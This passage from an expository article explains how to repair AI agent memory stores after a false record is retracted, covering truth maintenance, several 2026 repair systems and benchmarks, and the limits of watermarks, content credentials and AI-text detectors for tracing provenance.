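Record A loses its only justification, so it is retracted, along with B, which depends on it. Record C loses one justification but stays because the user test, which is unrelated to the timeout, still supports it. Record D needs both A and C, so it is retracted even though C stays. Deleting only A would have left B and D in place, while deleting everything connected to A would have removed good advice about the checkout page.

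Johan de Kleer's 1986 version lists, for each belief, the smallest sets of starting assumptions that are enough to support it. Here A, B and D each have one set, containing only the failed call. Record C has two, one with the failed call and one with the user test. Withdrawing the failed call removes every set that contains it, so only C still has support. A program can use these lists to find immediately which beliefs would still have support if a piece of evidence turned out to be wrong, though the number of sets can grow very quickly.

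Suppose record B relies on record A, and an agent then renews A by citing B. The two records now justify each other, so a program that only checks whether each one still has a justification would keep both. Doyle's system avoids this by requiring support that leads back to a starting point without looping. Wikipedia had no such rule, so the false date for the Casio watch survived there with the support of a BBC article that had repeated Wikipedia's error.

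### Repairing an agent's memory

Truth maintenance assumes that every justification is recorded exactly, but agents write their records in ordinary prose, with links that are incomplete at best. Software also cannot simply rebuild a withdrawn record from its remaining sources. *MemShift* points out that invalidation works well for tools that compile programs, because the same inputs always give the same result. A model asked to write a lesson again, however, may write a different one with a new mistake.

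Deleting only the facts taken directly from a withdrawn source leaves most of the contamination in place. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) examines knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. The software that builds them for agents usually records where each fact came from, but uses this record only for that kind of deletion. After a real retraction, the deletion reduced the share of contaminated queries from 32.2% to 28.0%. When the researchers withdrew one type of relationship instead, the share stayed at 36.8%, because the damage was in conclusions and summaries built on the facts. The paper recommends dividing an agent's output into narrow claims, each with its own evidence, so that a retraction can remove one claim without disturbing the rest.

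Several systems from 2026 try to repair the conclusions as well. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe theirs as truth maintenance for agent memory. It gives each record one of four states instead of just "in" or "out". In their example, an agent planning a trip learns that a hotel has sold out. The earlier memory of the hotel becomes "superseded", a claim it supported becomes "needs verification", and the decision based on that claim becomes "historical only". A memory that resembles the outdated one but doesn't depend on it stays "active". The system keeps all the text, so the agent can still answer questions about what it used to believe.

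In a test with 300 questions about 100 constructed cases, PACMI got three answers wrong. Without the step that passes changes along to dependent records, it got 11 wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. More importantly, the researchers themselves supplied the links between the old records. Wang and colleagues say the test shows what a system can do when it has the correct links, and that identifying those links from ordinary notes is a separate problem.

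Other systems address parts of that problem. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) presents Tether, in which a model extracts the reasons for each memory from the conversation but has access to only a limited part of the store. The paper also describes two related systems. When someone retracts a belief, MemTX repairs the records derived from it. MemoRepair formalizes how to repair anything built on a source that has become invalid.

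*TRACE* (2026) works in two stages. A scanner flags pairs of statements in which the later might undermine the earlier, and it is designed to flag too many rather than too few. A verifier then checks the original observations to see whether both statements could still be true. This second stage protects good records that merely share a subject with a bad one. For example, a change of destination can invalidate a restaurant recommendation for the old destination, but a later conversation about trains doesn't invalidate an itinerary.

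It is risky to rely on whichever agent reads a record to judge whether it is still valid. AAIF reports results from STALE, a set of 400 scenarios in which new evidence invalidates an old memory without contradicting it outright. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. Newer models may do better, but part of the difficulty was that models could recognise that a memory was outdated and still act on it.

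A store's own software can also block a correction. In tests of MemClaw, a commercial service for fleets of agents, a filter against duplicates could reject a record that contradicted an old one before the software marked the old one as replaced. A correction such as "The billing service needs a one-second timeout" could be mistaken for a duplicate because it looks very much like the note it corrects.

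### Copies that have changed or left the store

Even good links inside a store don't reach everything that came from a false record. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing whatever was derived from a bad record, or on what happens when agents go back to work after a repair. They point out that showing that an attack works takes only one successful path, while a recovery has to cover every place where the false information could take effect again.

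The survey follows information as it changes from a memory to a summary, then to a working rule, then to a file outside the store. Each change makes the copy harder to find. A text search for "30-second timeout" would miss a summary that says billing calls can take half a minute. An embedding search might find the summary, but not the unexplained number 30 in the refund program's settings. If a developer has sent the guide to a contractor, or an agent has posted the tip on a public exchange, the operator can't withdraw that copy.

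The surviving copies can also undo the repair. An agent that reads the refund program a month later may notice the long timeout, assume that somebody had a reason for it and write a new note saying so. It is therefore probably better to keep a withdrawn record than to erase it, but to hide its text from ordinary search results and show a short notice in its place, such as "The service does not need 30 seconds. That claim came from a call that failed during a restart." An agent that searches the subject then finds the correction before it repeats the mistake.

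An operator can extend the links beyond the store by logging each time an agent uses a record to change a file or send a message. After a retraction, the operator can use that log to find which settings to check and whom to tell. The log also lets the operator test the repair properly, by having agents resume their normal work for some weeks and looking for the claim again. Chen, Feng and colleagues call for this kind of long-term evaluation, because a false record that is gone on the day of the repair may come back later.

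### Watermarks, credentials and detectors on the web

Web pages rarely list the pages their human or machine authors relied on. Three technologies designed to identify where a text came from can partly substitute for such lists.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words. In one well-known design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count the words from the favoured half, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text. If 130 out of 200 words are from that half, the odds of this happening by chance are below one in 50,000, so the text almost certainly came from a model that uses the key.

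The pattern weakens when someone rewrites the text. If a person or another model replaces half of those 200 words, the expected number of favoured words falls to about 115, which ordinary text would reach about 2% of the time. Watermarks are also hard to detect in short texts, even without rewriting. With the same preference, a 20-word note would contain about 13 favoured words, and ordinary text reaches that number 13% of the time. Many records that agents write are little longer. A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text, since the author may have used a model without one, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can usually switch the watermark off.

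Content credentials attach a signed statement to a file. Under C2PA, the main open standard, a publisher states who made the file and with what tools, then cryptographically signs that statement together with a hash of the content. A valid signature shows that the holder of the key made the statement and that nobody has altered the file since. False matches are practically impossible, so the main weaknesses are stolen keys and publishers who sign untrue statements. A credential can also list the files that went into a work, which is the closest thing on the web to the links between records in a store. But credentials are attached to files, so when an agent copies a paragraph into its notes or summarises it, the new text has no credential.

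Detectors estimate from the text alone whether a model wrote it, so they need no cooperation from the author but can give only a probability, not proof. The two detectors that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested raised no false alarms on 200 human texts, but each missed about 30% of the articles from known AI-written sites. Zero false alarms in 200 texts is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5%. At those rates, a detector that checked 1,000 pages, 200 of them AI-written, would find about 140 of the 200 and might also wrongly flag up to 12 human-written pages. Paraphrasing, editing and translation make detection harder, and a new model may produce text unlike any the detector was trained on.

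None of these technologies can show that a text is true. Even if xAI watermarked every Grokipedia article and signed it with a valid credential, and a detector correctly identified Grok's prose, the article that said Bill Adair was manager of the Chicago White Sox would be just as wrong. An agent could, however, learn from the signatures that two Grokipedia articles share one author, and that the second shouldn't count as confirmation of the first.
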